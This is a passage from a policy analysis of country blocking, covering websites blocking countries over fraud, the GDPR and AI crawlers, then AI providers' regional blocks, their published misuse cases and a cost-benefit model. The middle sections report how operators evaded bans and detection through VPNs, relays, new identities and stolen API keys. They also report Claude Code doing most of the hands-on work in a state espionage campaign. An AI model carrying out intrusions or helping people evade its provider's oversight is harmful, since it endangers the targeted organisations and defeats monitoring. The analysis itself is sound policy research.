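After the second step, 42 sites remained unavailable in Pakistan and 19 in the African countries, about 0.6% and 0.3% of those tested. The third step confirmed that 14 sites were themselves refusing visitors from Pakistan and 13 were refusing visitors from the African countries. The true numbers are probably higher, because the researchers discarded every doubtful case. They also had no connection in Nigeria or Ghana, the countries that site owners complained about most, so they would have missed any site that blocked only those two.

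The websites of the supermarket chain Publix and the café chain Panera Bread loaded only from the United States rather than blocking a particular region, which suggests that the companies wanted only local visitors. Twelve sites refused Pakistan alone, and nine of those were in India. The researchers suspect that these blocks were a response to hackers in the two countries attacking each other's websites.

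Few block pages gave security as the reason, including one on the American loan site LendingTree, which refused visitors from Pakistan. Most pages gave no reason, and the researchers did not work out what share of the blocking was due to fraud.

A second study by the same team, *A Bestiary of Blocking* (Afroz, Javed and colleagues, 2018), looked at sites that use Cloudflare, because its refusal pages show what kind of rule a visitor has triggered. The researchers requested 85,421 of these sites from five places and found 524 whose owners had used Cloudflare's setting to ban a country. The team also counted the pages shown when a site suspected abuse, almost all of which asked visitors to solve a puzzle or wait while the site checked their browser.

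| Test connection | Sites refusing the country | Sites showing an abuse check or block |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 313 | 3,431 |
| Pakistan | 178 | 1,874 |
| Scotland | 175 | 1,417 |
| South Africa | 103 | 1,537 |
| United States | 32 | 1,255 |

The fairest comparison is between Ukraine and Scotland, because the team reached both through the same VPN provider. Connections from Ukraine received nearly twice as many country-based refusals as those from Scotland, and six times as many puzzles. Pakistan's figures are too low, since about 4,100 sites there failed at the address lookup, and those failures may have hidden further refusals.

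In every location, checks that a person can usually pass were far more common than country refusals, so a visitor in Ukraine was delayed much more often than blocked. Cloudflare's page shows that the owner has banned the visitor's country but gives no reason, so the 524 sites can't be sorted by whether their owners feared fraud or had other motives.

The European Union's data-protection law, the GDPR, gave some sites another reason to block countries. It took effect on 25 May 2018, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue. Afroz and colleagues retested the 7,081 sites from Britain, Bulgaria and Germany and found 74 that had loaded in all three before that date and in none afterwards. Forty-seven of these showed a notice citing the GDPR or legal reasons, and all 47 were local news sites. A newspaper in Nebraska earns almost nothing from readers in Bulgaria, so it decided,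 as the kitchenware shop had, that serving them wasn't worth the risk, which here was a fine rather than stolen goods, though blocking Europe also shut out Nebraskans living there.

With sanctions as a further motive, a count of blocked sites is a poor measure of how much site owners fear fraud.

### Crawlers and open-source projects

A crawler is a program that downloads web pages automatically. Search engines have long used crawlers to build their indexes, and AI companies use them to collect text and code for training models. Crawlers can harm even a volunteer project that sells nothing, because heavy crawling slows the site for everyone and the project has little money for servers.

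Crawlers strain sites that host code more than most other sites. A news article is the same for every reader, so the server can store one copy and send it out with little work. A code site has to generate many of its pages on request, such as a list of who last changed each line of a file. A crawler that follows every link will request millions of these pages, most of which no person has ever opened.

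Slashdot, a news site for programmers, summarised reports from March 2025 that AI companies' bots made up as much as 97% of the traffic at some open-source projects. One of the projects was Fedora, a free operating system whose volunteers share code on a site called Pagure. Kevin Fenzi, one of its administrators, wrote that the project had blocked all traffic from Brazil after repeated attempts to reduce the bot traffic failed. The block shut out a country of more than 200 million people, including any Fedora contributors there.

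Other projects had trouble with Brazilian addresses too. In *Wiki under heavy load by new wave of scrapers*, Jonglez (2025) told fellow developers of OpenWrt, free software for home routers, in April 2025 that their wiki had been under heavy load for days. The requests came from a huge number of household connections. Most were in Brazil but many were elsewhere, so blocking Brazil would have removed only part of the load. Many requests were also labelled as coming from implausibly old software, such as Windows 98.

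In November 2025 the discussion forum Endless Sphere blocked Brazil after a fourfold increase in bots. Its administrator, neptronix (2025), in *Brazil mass IP addresses AI scraping attack 11/02/2025*, apologised to Brazilians and suggested that they connect through a VPN. The post put the fraudulent share of Brazilian traffic above 99.99% but also said there was no way to tell which visits were genuine, so the percentage can only be a guess. Even if correct, it would describe requests rather than people. A hundred Brazilians reading 50 pages a day make 5,000 requests, and a crawler can make far more than that in a few hours.

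### Whose computers these are

The crawlers probably reached these sites through residential proxies, so whoever directed them may not have been in Brazil. In *Scrapers and ideas for how to deal with them*, a thread on Fedora's forum, Fenzi suggested that a company offers a free browser plug-in, perhaps a VPN, with terms that let it use the customer's connection. He thought that once hundreds of thousands of people have installed it, the company sells access to their connections to someone who wants to copy websites. Jonglez thought the owners of the connections were being paid. Developers at Sourceware, which hosts programming tools, also suspected free VPN services.

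All of them inferred this from traffic patterns, and none could name the plug-ins or the buyers. The claim that AI companies were behind the crawling is the same kind of inference. It is reasonable, because few others would want millions of pages of old code, but a site owner can't confirm it from server records.

If they are right, a block on Brazil shuts people out because others in the country installed a bad plug-in. The crawler's operator can avoid the block by asking the proxy company for addresses in another country, but a programmer who lives in Brazil is still blocked. Country was a much better indicator of who was responsible in the shop owners' complaints of 2018, since at least some of the people placing the fraudulent orders were probably in the country the shop blocked.

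### Narrower defences

Site owners usually tried several other measures before blocking a country, and many adopted new ones afterwards. The mildest is a robots.txt file, which tells crawlers what they may collect. The code-hosting site SourceHut uses its file to allow search engines and archives but forbid collecting data to train models. DeVault (2025) quotes the file's warning that SourceHut will block the address ranges of anyone who ignores it. Blocking address ranges works against a company that crawls from its own data centre. Sourceware also blocked address ranges that were abusing its servers, but *scraperbot protection*, a message to its developers, reports that this "helped only so much" because the crawlers used so many addresses and posed as ordinary browsers.

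A rate limit slows down any address that sends too many requests, so it fails when a crawler spreads its requests across many addresses. If a million household addresses each request three pages an hour, the site receives more than 800 requests a second, yet no address sends more than a person reading would. A stricter limit would slow down ordinary readers first, especially in countries such as Algeria and Ethiopia, where most mobile users share addresses.

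Many projects turned to proof of work. Before showing a page, the site sends the visitor's browser a small mathematical puzzle that takes many guesses to solve but only one step to check. A browser that solves it gets a temporary pass. GNOME, which makes a desktop for Linux, put one such program, Anubis, in front of its code site, and Fedora later did the same.

The puzzle costs a crawler's operator very little. If it takes two seconds of computing, a million pages take about 560 hours on one processor core, which would cost perhaps $20 to $30 to rent from a cloud company. Proof of work therefore mainly stops crawlers that can't run the puzzle's code, or whose makers haven't adapted them, and some of the crawlers visiting Fedora were already getting through. People with old phones wait longest, and people who switch off JavaScript, the language the puzzle is written in, can't get in at all.

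Anubis also blocked useful programs. In December 2025 it was blocking a tool that Red Hat, the company that sponsors Fedora, used to track which packages might have security flaws (Red Hat's *Allow Deptopia to scrape kojipkgs in order to do vulnerability management*). Red Hat staff had to ask Fedora to exempt the tool's network addresses. A volunteer made a similar request for a script that helped find unmaintained packages (Red Hat's *distgit API and extras requests are blocked by Anubis*). Both programs were requesting data that Fedora publishes for programs to read.

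Signed requests could remove that problem. A crawler's owner publishes a public key and signs each request with the matching private key, so a site can recognise the crawler wherever it connects from and decide whether to admit it. Cloudflare began supporting such signatures in 2025. They help honest bots identify themselves, but a crawler disguised as a home user in São Paulo will not sign its requests.

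In *Scrapers and ideas for how to deal with them*, an administrator reported that crawling had slowed the service for everyone. Blocking the two kinds of page that took the most computing to produce, the line-by-line record of changes and the file history, brought the service back to normal. The crawlers kept copying other pages, but those were quick to produce. Programmers everywhere lost two useful features, but nobody lost access because of where they lived. Another participant proposed hiding all content behind a login, which would keep out most crawlers but also every casual reader.

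### Whether the country blocks worked

There is little evidence that country blocks reduce fraud or load, and almost none about how long any reduction lasts. The shop owner who stopped receiving Nigerian orders had blocked Nigeria, which would stop honest orders as well as fraudulent ones. The owner who sent visitors to a false "site is down" page thought it worked because less traffic came from the blocked countries. Neither said whether total fraud had fallen, so the fraudsters may only have changed their apparent location.

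A useful test would track a shop's losses from all countries for several months before and after a block, and compare them with the losses of similar shops that blocked nobody. Payment companies have the records needed for this. Neither 2018 study included such a comparison, because both were designed only to find the blocks.

The claim that blocking reduces server load is more plausible, because refusing a request takes a server much less work than building a page. How long the reduction lasts depends on how quickly the crawlers switch to addresses in other countries. Without a comparison, a fall in one site's traffic after a ban would not show whether the ban had worked, because the crawler might have finished copying the site.

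Fedora's trouble with crawlers outlasted its block on Brazil. In June 2026, fifteen months after that block was reported, the project's annual conference included a talk on running an open-source community among hostile crawlers. The talk's summary, Flock to Fedora's *scrapers gotta scrape scrape scrape* (2026), described them as affecting the internet "more and more".

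## Misuse traced to countries that were already blocked

AI companies can sometimes find out when someone has got around a country block, because they can read what users type. For example, a propagandist who asks for help with a plan for his ministry reveals where he works. A website that blocks Brazil, by contrast, usually can't tell whether the same crawler has come back through another country. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish accounts of misuse they have caught, often with the country it came from. If the company didn't support that country, its block failed to keep those people out.

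### Where the operators were

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from distillation by Chinese laboratories, the report describes 37 operations. The table gives the country where Anthropic said the operators were or, if it named no location, the country of the government or company behind them. The third column counts operations that OpenAI and Anthropic linked to a country in other reports since February 2025. "Blocked" means the company reporting the operation did not support that country.

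| Country | Anthropic's September 2026 report | Other reports | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 9: hacking by students, four surveillance operations, three weapons projects, fake dating apps | 12 | Blocked |
| Iran | 5: state propaganda, two operations against Iranians at home, profiling of Israelis, tracking of US warships | 1 | Blocked |
| Russia | 4: espionage, state-media articles, a drone swarm, purchases for the defence industry | 3 | Blocked |
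| North Korea | 0 | 2 | Blocked |
| Central African Republic, Mali, Yemen | 1 each: radio propaganda, phone surveillance, guided rockets | 0 | Blocked by Anthropic, not by OpenAI |
| Withheld by Anthropic | 5: biological research | 0 | Blocked |
| Bangladesh, France, Kenya, Turkey, United Arab Emirates | 1 each: all covert influence | 0 | Permitted |
| Israel and Singapore | 1: a surveillance company | 0 | Permitted |
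| Cambodia, Philippines | 0 | 3: two scams, comment spam | Permitted |
| None given | 5 | Not counted | Unknown |

Blocked countries account for 44 of the 53 operations whose status is known, and China alone for 21. The figures from other reports are minimums, because OpenAI's summaries group some cases together. Two companies may also have reported the same operation.

OpenAI supplied most of the cases in the third column. In February 2025, its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described two operations that appeared to come from China. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) traced four of its ten cases to China and linked others to Russia, Iran, Cambodia and the Philippines. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) added a Cambodian scam network and a Russian influence operation that had returned after an earlier ban. OpenAI's bans that month also covered a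 Chinese operation, the subject of its *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025), and accounts linked to North Korea, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two more Chinese operations and referred back to one from February, run by someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. Paganini (2026) reports in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* that the latest Russian case involved a fake think tank that claimed to be in Israel. The remaining three cases come from Anthropic. One is the espionage campaign described below, and The Day After AI's *Anthropic Report Highlights AI Misuse in Cyber Extortion, Fraud and Ransomware* (2025) attributes the other two to North Korean operatives and a Chinese-linked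 group.

Google's findings are harder to count because news summaries of them list the states involved rather than individual operations. State-backed groups from China, Iran, Russia and North Korea misused its Gemini model in 2025, according to iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* (2025). Google does not support Gemini in any of the four countries.

Anthropic tied five of the Russian and Iranian operations to a state without saying where the operators were. A Russian state journalist could be working in Moldova, for example, though Anthropic's ownership rule would still bar him.

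### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code for espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) lists technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among roughly 30 targets. A few of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

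Anthropic has not explained publicly how the group got past its block on China, but Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, gave Congress a partial answer. He testified under oath that the group had spent significant resources on network infrastructure to get around the company's safeguards and detection (transcript in House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

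The group's sustained activity eventually led to its detection. At its peak, the group ran several operations a second, far faster than a person could work. Graham seems to have said that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, though the transcript is garbled at this point. The company then spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the affected organisations.

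The country block probably made little difference. Some of the group's spending on networks may have gone toward reaching Claude from China, but state hackers also hide their location from victims and police. If the block had worked, the group could have tried another model. Anthropic expects similar misuse of every leading model, and most of the other software involved was free and publicly available.

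### North Korean remote workers

North Korea places programmers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false names and takes most of their wages. Anthropic (2025) reported in August that some of them were using Claude to prepare applications, pass technical tests and do the work at large American technology companies. Some apparently could not program or write professional English without it. Anthropic banned the accounts and improved its tools for matching known signs of the scheme.

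American providers must block North Korea, but many North Korean remote IT workers live in China or Russia and get hired by posing as Americans. An accomplice in the United States receives the employer's laptop and keeps it connected so the worker can control it from abroad. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years in prison for hosting such laptops. Her part of the scheme reached more than 300 companies and earned over $17 million.

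If the worker opens Claude on one of those laptops, Anthropic sees an American address. If the employer pays for Claude, the customer is American too. An identity check might not help, because the worker has already borrowed or stolen someone's identity to get the job. The country block therefore adds almost no obstacle beyond those the worker overcame to be hired.

Losing Claude wouldn't necessarily end the fraud either. Routine programming doesn't need the best model, and many employers now give their staff an AI assistant.

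### A research platform that returned within days

In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus to study changes that help it spread and escape immunity. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but they intended to do the work at a military institute.

Anthropic found a platform that provided AI models to dozens of life scientists in countries the company doesn't serve. The platform passed their requests through American servers and used an arrangement under which the provider keeps no record of conversations. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relays, and warned other AI companies and governments.

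The operator regained access within days. Within weeks it was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, and its customers were still reaching Claude through Anthropic's partners. The operator also began sending biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. The chikungunya work continued, and Claude helped edit the results. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and such research can lead to vaccines as well as weapons.

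The country block did not keep the platform out, but the classifier stopped the original request. In a similar case, a researcher in another unsupported region exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. Safeguards on the stronger models limited the researcher to two of Anthropic's weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models gave mainly clerical help.

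### Misuse that a country list can't catch

The nine operations from permitted countries did not have to evade a country block. A French advertising agency used Claude to run about 70 fake news websites, which published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. A technology company in Istanbul sold a system for manipulating Malaysian elections, with about a thousand fake accounts on X. One person in rural Bangladesh produced made-up political news for livestreams, rotating through 29 Claude accounts.

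Hackers can also work through someone else's account. A French-speaking activist attacked European political parties for a month using API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. Extortionists linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks. In both cases, the requests appeared to come from customers Anthropic had already accepted.

Some people in blocked countries reached Claude without knowing it, so the block couldn't discourage them. The Chinese company Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days to collect the answers for distillation. One customer, who Anthropic thinks is probably linked to the Chinese military, believed that Moonshot's own model was analysing his surveillance footage of a targeted person.

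A consultant in Bamako, Mali, used Claude to design a system that would monitor about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic does not serve Mali, but OpenAI does, so he could have opened a ChatGPT account there without hiding his location. The finished system runs on locally installed models, and Anthropic's ban did not affect it.

### Why the count can't measure prevention

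We can't tell from the 44 operations in blocked countries what share of all misuse comes from those countries, because the companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its examples "aren't typical misuse". It looks for notable and novel cases, so a Chinese spying operation is much more likely to appear than card theft in the United States. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse alone, many more than it has described in case studies.

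Investigators may also find misuse from blocked countries more easily. Anthropic looks for accounts that seem to operate from China, Russia or Iran, and can demand identification from their holders. A fraudster in Tehran can therefore attract attention through his location as well as his conduct, unlike one in Toronto. The companies also have political interests. When Graham testified to Congress about the espionage campaign, he also urged it to preserve America's lead over China in advanced computing chips. Anthropic's findings may still be true, but readers have reason to be careful about which cases it emphasises.

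Attribution is also uncertain. Investigators rely on language, targets, working methods and details that operators accidentally reveal. They are often more confident about the operators' country than about who employs them. Anthropic described the operation against Uyghurs in Syria as based in China, but had low confidence in its view that a contractor, not a state security body, was responsible. Skilled operators who hide every clue will either be reported without a country or go undetected.

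The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison group. A hacker who sees "unsupported country", gives up and turns to a Chinese model leaves no case for Anthropic to investigate. The 44 operations could represent 44 of 50 groups that tried to get in, or 44 of 5,000. The blocks would be almost useless in the first case and very effective in the second, but the published reports would look the same.

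Evidence from victims could fill part of the gap. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) draws partly on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, into break-ins at other organisations. Such investigations can reveal attackers who used another company's model, but not people who never attacked anyone because they couldn't get a good enough model.

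OpenAI and Anthropic could run a better test, because OpenAI serves 13 countries that Anthropic does not. They could count scams and other common misuse by country, using the same definitions. If Anthropic's block works, Claude should have less misuse from Ethiopia than ChatGPT does, after allowing for the difference between the two services in neighbouring Kenya, which both companies serve. The companies would also need to identify people in Ethiopia who hide their location. Neither company has published such a comparison, or figures showing how many people it refuses at sign-up and how many of them later get in.

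### What a leaky block might still achieve

Supporters of country blocks can argue that the blocks make misuse harder even though determined groups get through. An operator in China has to arrange a foreign connection and phone number, and replace them when the provider closes an account. OpenAI couldn't tell why the two influence operations it reported in June 2026 went to this trouble when they could have used Chinese models. If the operators thought ChatGPT was better, a tighter block would have left them with a model they considered worse.

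That loss may be small for much of the work. These operators mainly wanted short comments and cartoons, such as complaints that data centres raise electricity bills, and most of their posts drew little or no response. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors also combine models from different companies. State agencies can also evade blocks easily, especially through relay services.

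Repeated bans should also make it harder for an operation to grow. But the virology platform recovered within days, and the Bangladeshi operator had to keep changing accounts even though Anthropic served his country. Providers can impose that burden in any country by banning people for what they do. A country rule also lets a provider close accounts before their owners have done anything wrong, but those closures are the most likely to shut out harmless people.

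The argument that regional rules provide grounds for bans is more persuasive, because harmful and harmless work can look alike. Two researchers in unsupported regions used Claude to study venoms and redesign toxins. They presented the work as largely medical, and Anthropic's biological classifier let most of it through, as intended. Anthropic could not establish whether they meant any harm, but in May 2026 it could ban both for breaking its regional rules. It also used those rules against a buyer who served Russian defence customers and whose individual requests for prices and tender documents looked ordinary.

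The same rule would not have stopped a toxin researcher in a permitted country, and it blocks many people doing ordinary work. In 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It also linked nine accounts to the Russian team building an autonomous drone swarm, and eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work. For advanced biology, Anthropic now favours giving access to vetted users, which would let a provider judge a scientist and her institution instead of her country.

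Supporters also argue that users' attempts to hide their location help investigators. Anthropic linked one biology account to a network of fake accounts it had already banned through proxies they shared, and it found that two Chinese police and security operations used the same commercial VPN server. VPN use alone is a weak clue, though.

A block can also deprive investigators of information. Operators at three Iranian propaganda institutions used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to open their accounts, then repeatedly told Claude where they were, whom they worked for and what their jobs were. If a provider accepted local phone numbers, some users like these would reveal their country when they signed up. US sanctions rule that out for Iran, but China is under no such embargo, so a provider could accept people there who register openly and watch their accounts more closely.

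## Estimating what a block stops and whom it shuts out

Published misuse cases can't show how many people a country block kept out, but simple arithmetic can show when a block would do more good than harm. Take a country with M misusers and L legitimate users. Let e_m and e_l be the two groups' evasion rates, and s the share of stopped misusers who find an adequate substitute. Then:

- misuse stopped = M × (1 − e_m) × (1 − s)
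- collateral exclusion = L × (1 − e_l)

Suppose 1,000,000 people in a country would use a chatbot for ordinary purposes and 100 would misuse it. Suppose also that 90% of the misusers get round the block, because they are determined, but only 30% of the ordinary users do. The block then keeps out 10 misusers. If half of them find a substitute, it stops 5. It also shuts out 700,000 ordinary users, or 140,000 for each misuser stopped.

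If misusers evade the block at the same rate as everyone else (e_m = 0.3) and have no substitute (s = 0), the block stops 70 misusers. It still shuts out 700,000 people, which is now 10,000 for each misuser stopped.

Whether the block is worthwhile in either case depends on how much harm the misusers would do. If access is worth $100 a year to each legitimate user, the block costs those users $70 million a year. To justify that cost, each of the 5 misusers would have to do $14 million of harm a year, or each of the 70 would have to do $1 million. Most spammers do far less than $1 million of harm a year, but a successful ransomware gang could do more than $14 million.

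The formula counts every misuser equally, but some do far more harm than others. Suppose ten of the 100 misusers are state-backed groups that cause 90% of the harm and all evade the block, while the other 90 cause equal shares of the rest. The 5 misusers the block stops would then be 5% of the total but account for only about 0.6% of the harm.

### What is known about each term

| Term | Best available evidence | Main weakness |
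|---|---|---|
| M, misusers | Cases that AI companies publish | Leaves out people the companies never caught or chose not to describe |
| L, legitimate users | Use per person in a similar permitted country | Demand, income and means of payment differ |
| e_m, misusers' evasion | None | A misuser who gives up leaves no record |
| e_l, legitimate users' evasion | Traces of ChatGPT in scientific papers; surveys and traffic data on VPNs | Scientists are unusual, and having a VPN doesn't mean using it for AI |
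| s, substitution | Tests of open-weight models against closed ones | Tests measure ability, not whether a model is good enough for a given misuser |

The best evidence is on how often legitimate users evade blocks, but even that is hard to interpret. The evasion rate is use under a block divided by what use would have been without one. For the preprints that Bao and colleagues studied, dividing China's 22% by the permitted countries' 11% gives a rate of 2, which is impossible, so the preprints can't be used to calculate an exact rate. In biology and medicine, scientists in the other blocked countries also appeared to use ChatGPT more than those in permitted ones.

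The rate for scientists may therefore be close to 1. For the general public in China, it is probably below 0.1, judging by how few people there use a VPN, so L for China should include only people who can already get past Beijing's filter.

The assumption that misusers evade more often than others is plausible but untested. Bao and colleagues cite research on digital piracy, which suggests that bans make copying burdensome enough to discourage casual users but perhaps not professionals. Casual users of AI include both a person who wants help with a letter and a teenager who wants to try out a scam, so a block might discourage both.

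These gaps in the evidence make the number of misusers stopped much more uncertain than the number of people shut out. If e_l is between 0.05 and 0.9, the block in the example shuts out between 100,000 and 950,000 people, a tenfold range. If e_m is between 0.3 and 0.99 and s is between 0 and 0.9, it stops between 0.1 and 70 misusers. A company can therefore be fairly sure that its block shuts out a great many people while having almost no idea whether it stops any misusers.

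### What a block does to VPN use as a warning sign

A block also makes the misusers who get through harder to find. In the example, 90 misusers evade it. Suppose they all use VPNs, and that 10,000 other people in the country would use one anyway, for work or privacy. If these were the only VPN users, about 0.9% would be misusers. But the block also gives 300,000 legitimate users a reason to hide their location. If they all used VPNs too, the share would fall to about 0.03%.

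Suppose the provider has software that flags 90% of hostile VPN users and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. Without the extra 300,000, it flags 81 misusers and 100 innocent people, so nearly half the flagged accounts belong to misusers. With them, it flags the same 81 misusers and about 3,100 innocent people, and an investigator would have to check about 39 accounts for each misuser found. Closing all the flagged accounts would be quicker but would shut out another 3,100 innocent people.

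Italy's ChatGPT ban shows that a block can lead many people to use tools to get around it. Bonabi and colleagues report that the surge in VPN searches was over once the ban ended. Kreitmeir and Raschky think people turned to Tor's unlisted entry points to reduce the risk of being refused access. If so, ordinary Italians were hiding their connections in the same way a careful hacker would.

This argument applies only to misusers who would hide their location even without a block, as state hackers usually do. Others might sign up from their home country if they could. They would then be 100 people among a million, or 0.01%, an even smaller share. But the provider would know which country they were in and could take that into account when examining suspicious behaviour.

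### How good the substitutes are

The main substitutes for a blocked American model are open-weight models, and Chinese companies make most of the best ones. Several organisations have measured how far these models lag behind the best closed models, whose makers keep the weights private. The most detailed tests are in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need an expert. It also ran simulated attacks on whole networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

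| Tester and date | Open-weight model | Type of work | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Mixed benchmarks | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated attacks on networks | Up to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking tests | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Simulated attacks on networks | About 5 months |

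The first row comes from CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. DeepSeek estimated its own lag at three to six months. The Epoch AI figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

The last row is the most important for judging the US order of June 2026. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, CAISI (2026) and AISI jointly found it well below the newest closed models at hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the follow-up model did much better, matching Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, although neither model completed the hardest one. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, about five months after the order. If the licence requirement had stayed in place, it would have delayed foreign hackers' access to this level of skill by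 about that long.

Measures of general ability show a smaller gap. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released a month earlier, on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The gap could widen again. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that chip export controls and the crackdown on distillation may leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

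The quality of the substitutes therefore depends partly on the blocked models. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and that American firms also help supply the data that trains Chinese ones. So if a Chinese laboratory can evade a block, everyone else in the blocked country, including misusers, gets a better model to switch to.

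Open-weight models are also cheap. AISI estimates that one simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's older Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The largest models are harder to run independently. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, has 3 trillion parameters and needs a data centre's hardware. Most people would use a copy run by Moonshot or a cloud company, and either could refuse a customer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that hosting sites can also remove a model, which deters casual misusers, but nobody can recall the copies that people already have.

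A block could make things worse when a misuser finds a substitute, though the formula counts this as no change. On Claude or ChatGPT, the provider can read a misuser's requests, refuse some of them and close the account. AISI points out that these controls no longer apply everywhere once a model's weights are public, and that people can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Some of the misusers in the s term have therefore moved to models where nobody monitors their use.

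### Reactions to the June suspension

Several commentators expected the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to drive customers to Chinese models. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that shares in Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) rose more than 30% on the next trading day. The company presented its new GLM-5.2 as a model that nobody could withdraw. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, predicted that companies and governments would explore models from outside the United States, including Chinese models and those of Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada.

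None of this shows that customers switched. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 around the same time, which could explain the rise in its shares. Gordon also notes that the four most-used models on OpenRouter the previous week were all Chinese, but most of that week came before the order. Price is a more likely reason for their popularity, since a million output tokens cost $3.48 from DeepSeek V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5.

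The order may have had more effect on long-term plans. A company choosing a model for a product it will sell for years has to consider whether the US government might cut off access to the model. A Chinese model on the company's own servers avoids that risk, even if it is six months behind. South Korea was already funding a competition to develop its own models, and days after the order the founder of the Korean start-up Upstage called AI a "strategic national asset".

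### Tasks for which the gap matters

A misuser needs only a model that is good enough for his purpose. Models have long been good enough for spam, propaganda and phishing emails, and they are now good enough for much ordinary work. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, for general text and cost 40% less. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* (2026), a study of how investors responded to two Chinese releases, reports that open models match closed ones on several economically valuable tasks. It cites one developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek.

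The gap matters more for long or unusual work. In AISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 lagged further on the simulated attacks than on the short tasks, although AISI warned that the simulations were weaker evidence because there were fewer of them. AISI also could not tell whether the models stopped because they lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

*Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) describes open models as "qualitatively less useful" for theoretical physics and warns that institutions would put their theorists at a disadvantage by restricting them to such models. A country block puts physicists in Tehran or Minsk who can't evade it at the same disadvantage.

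Biological misuse is harder to judge. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a test OpenAI ran before releasing an open-weight model in August 2025. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, and Chinese open-weight models did about as well. On that evidence, s for biological misuse was already high in 2025. But answering questions is easier than guiding someone through months of failed experiments, and the best closed models have improved a lot since then.

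Good substitutes help legitimate users as well. If 80% of the 700,000 people shut out in the example could manage with a Chinese model, only 140,000 would lose something they couldn't replace. In general, the better the alternatives, the less misuse a block stops and the less it harms legitimate users. Because good alternatives reduce both, whether a block is worthwhile depends on whether a larger share of misusers or of legitimate users needs the best models.

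### Narrower controls by the same sums

The table shows three narrower controls applied to the same invented country, which has 1,000,000 legitimate users and 100 misusers. We assume again that half of the stopped misusers find a substitute. The first two controls replace the block, and the third modifies it.

| Control | Assumptions | Misusers stopped | Legitimate users shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
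| Country block | As in the first example | 5 | 700,000 |
| Bans for conduct | The provider catches 30% of misusers, 60% of those return, and it wrongly bans 1 in 1,000 others | 6 | 1,000 |
| Vetted access to a dangerous capability | 40 misusers and 2,000 others need it; vetting refuses 90% of the misusers and 20% of the others | 18 | 400, from that capability only |
| Country block with exemptions | 5,000 people qualify, the provider admits 90% of them, and one blocked misuser gets in by posing as one | 4.5 | About 697,000 |

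These figures are guesses, but they would have to be very wrong to reverse the ranking, because the differences in the last column are so large. Even if the provider wrongly banned 1 in 20 legitimate users for their conduct, it would shut out only 50,000 people.

**Bans for conduct** also catch misusers in permitted countries, whom a country block does not stop. For example, Anthropic's rules against deceptive campaigns forbid both running them and building tools for them (*2026 Usage Policy update*, 2026). The main drawback is that the provider usually has to see some misuse before it can act.

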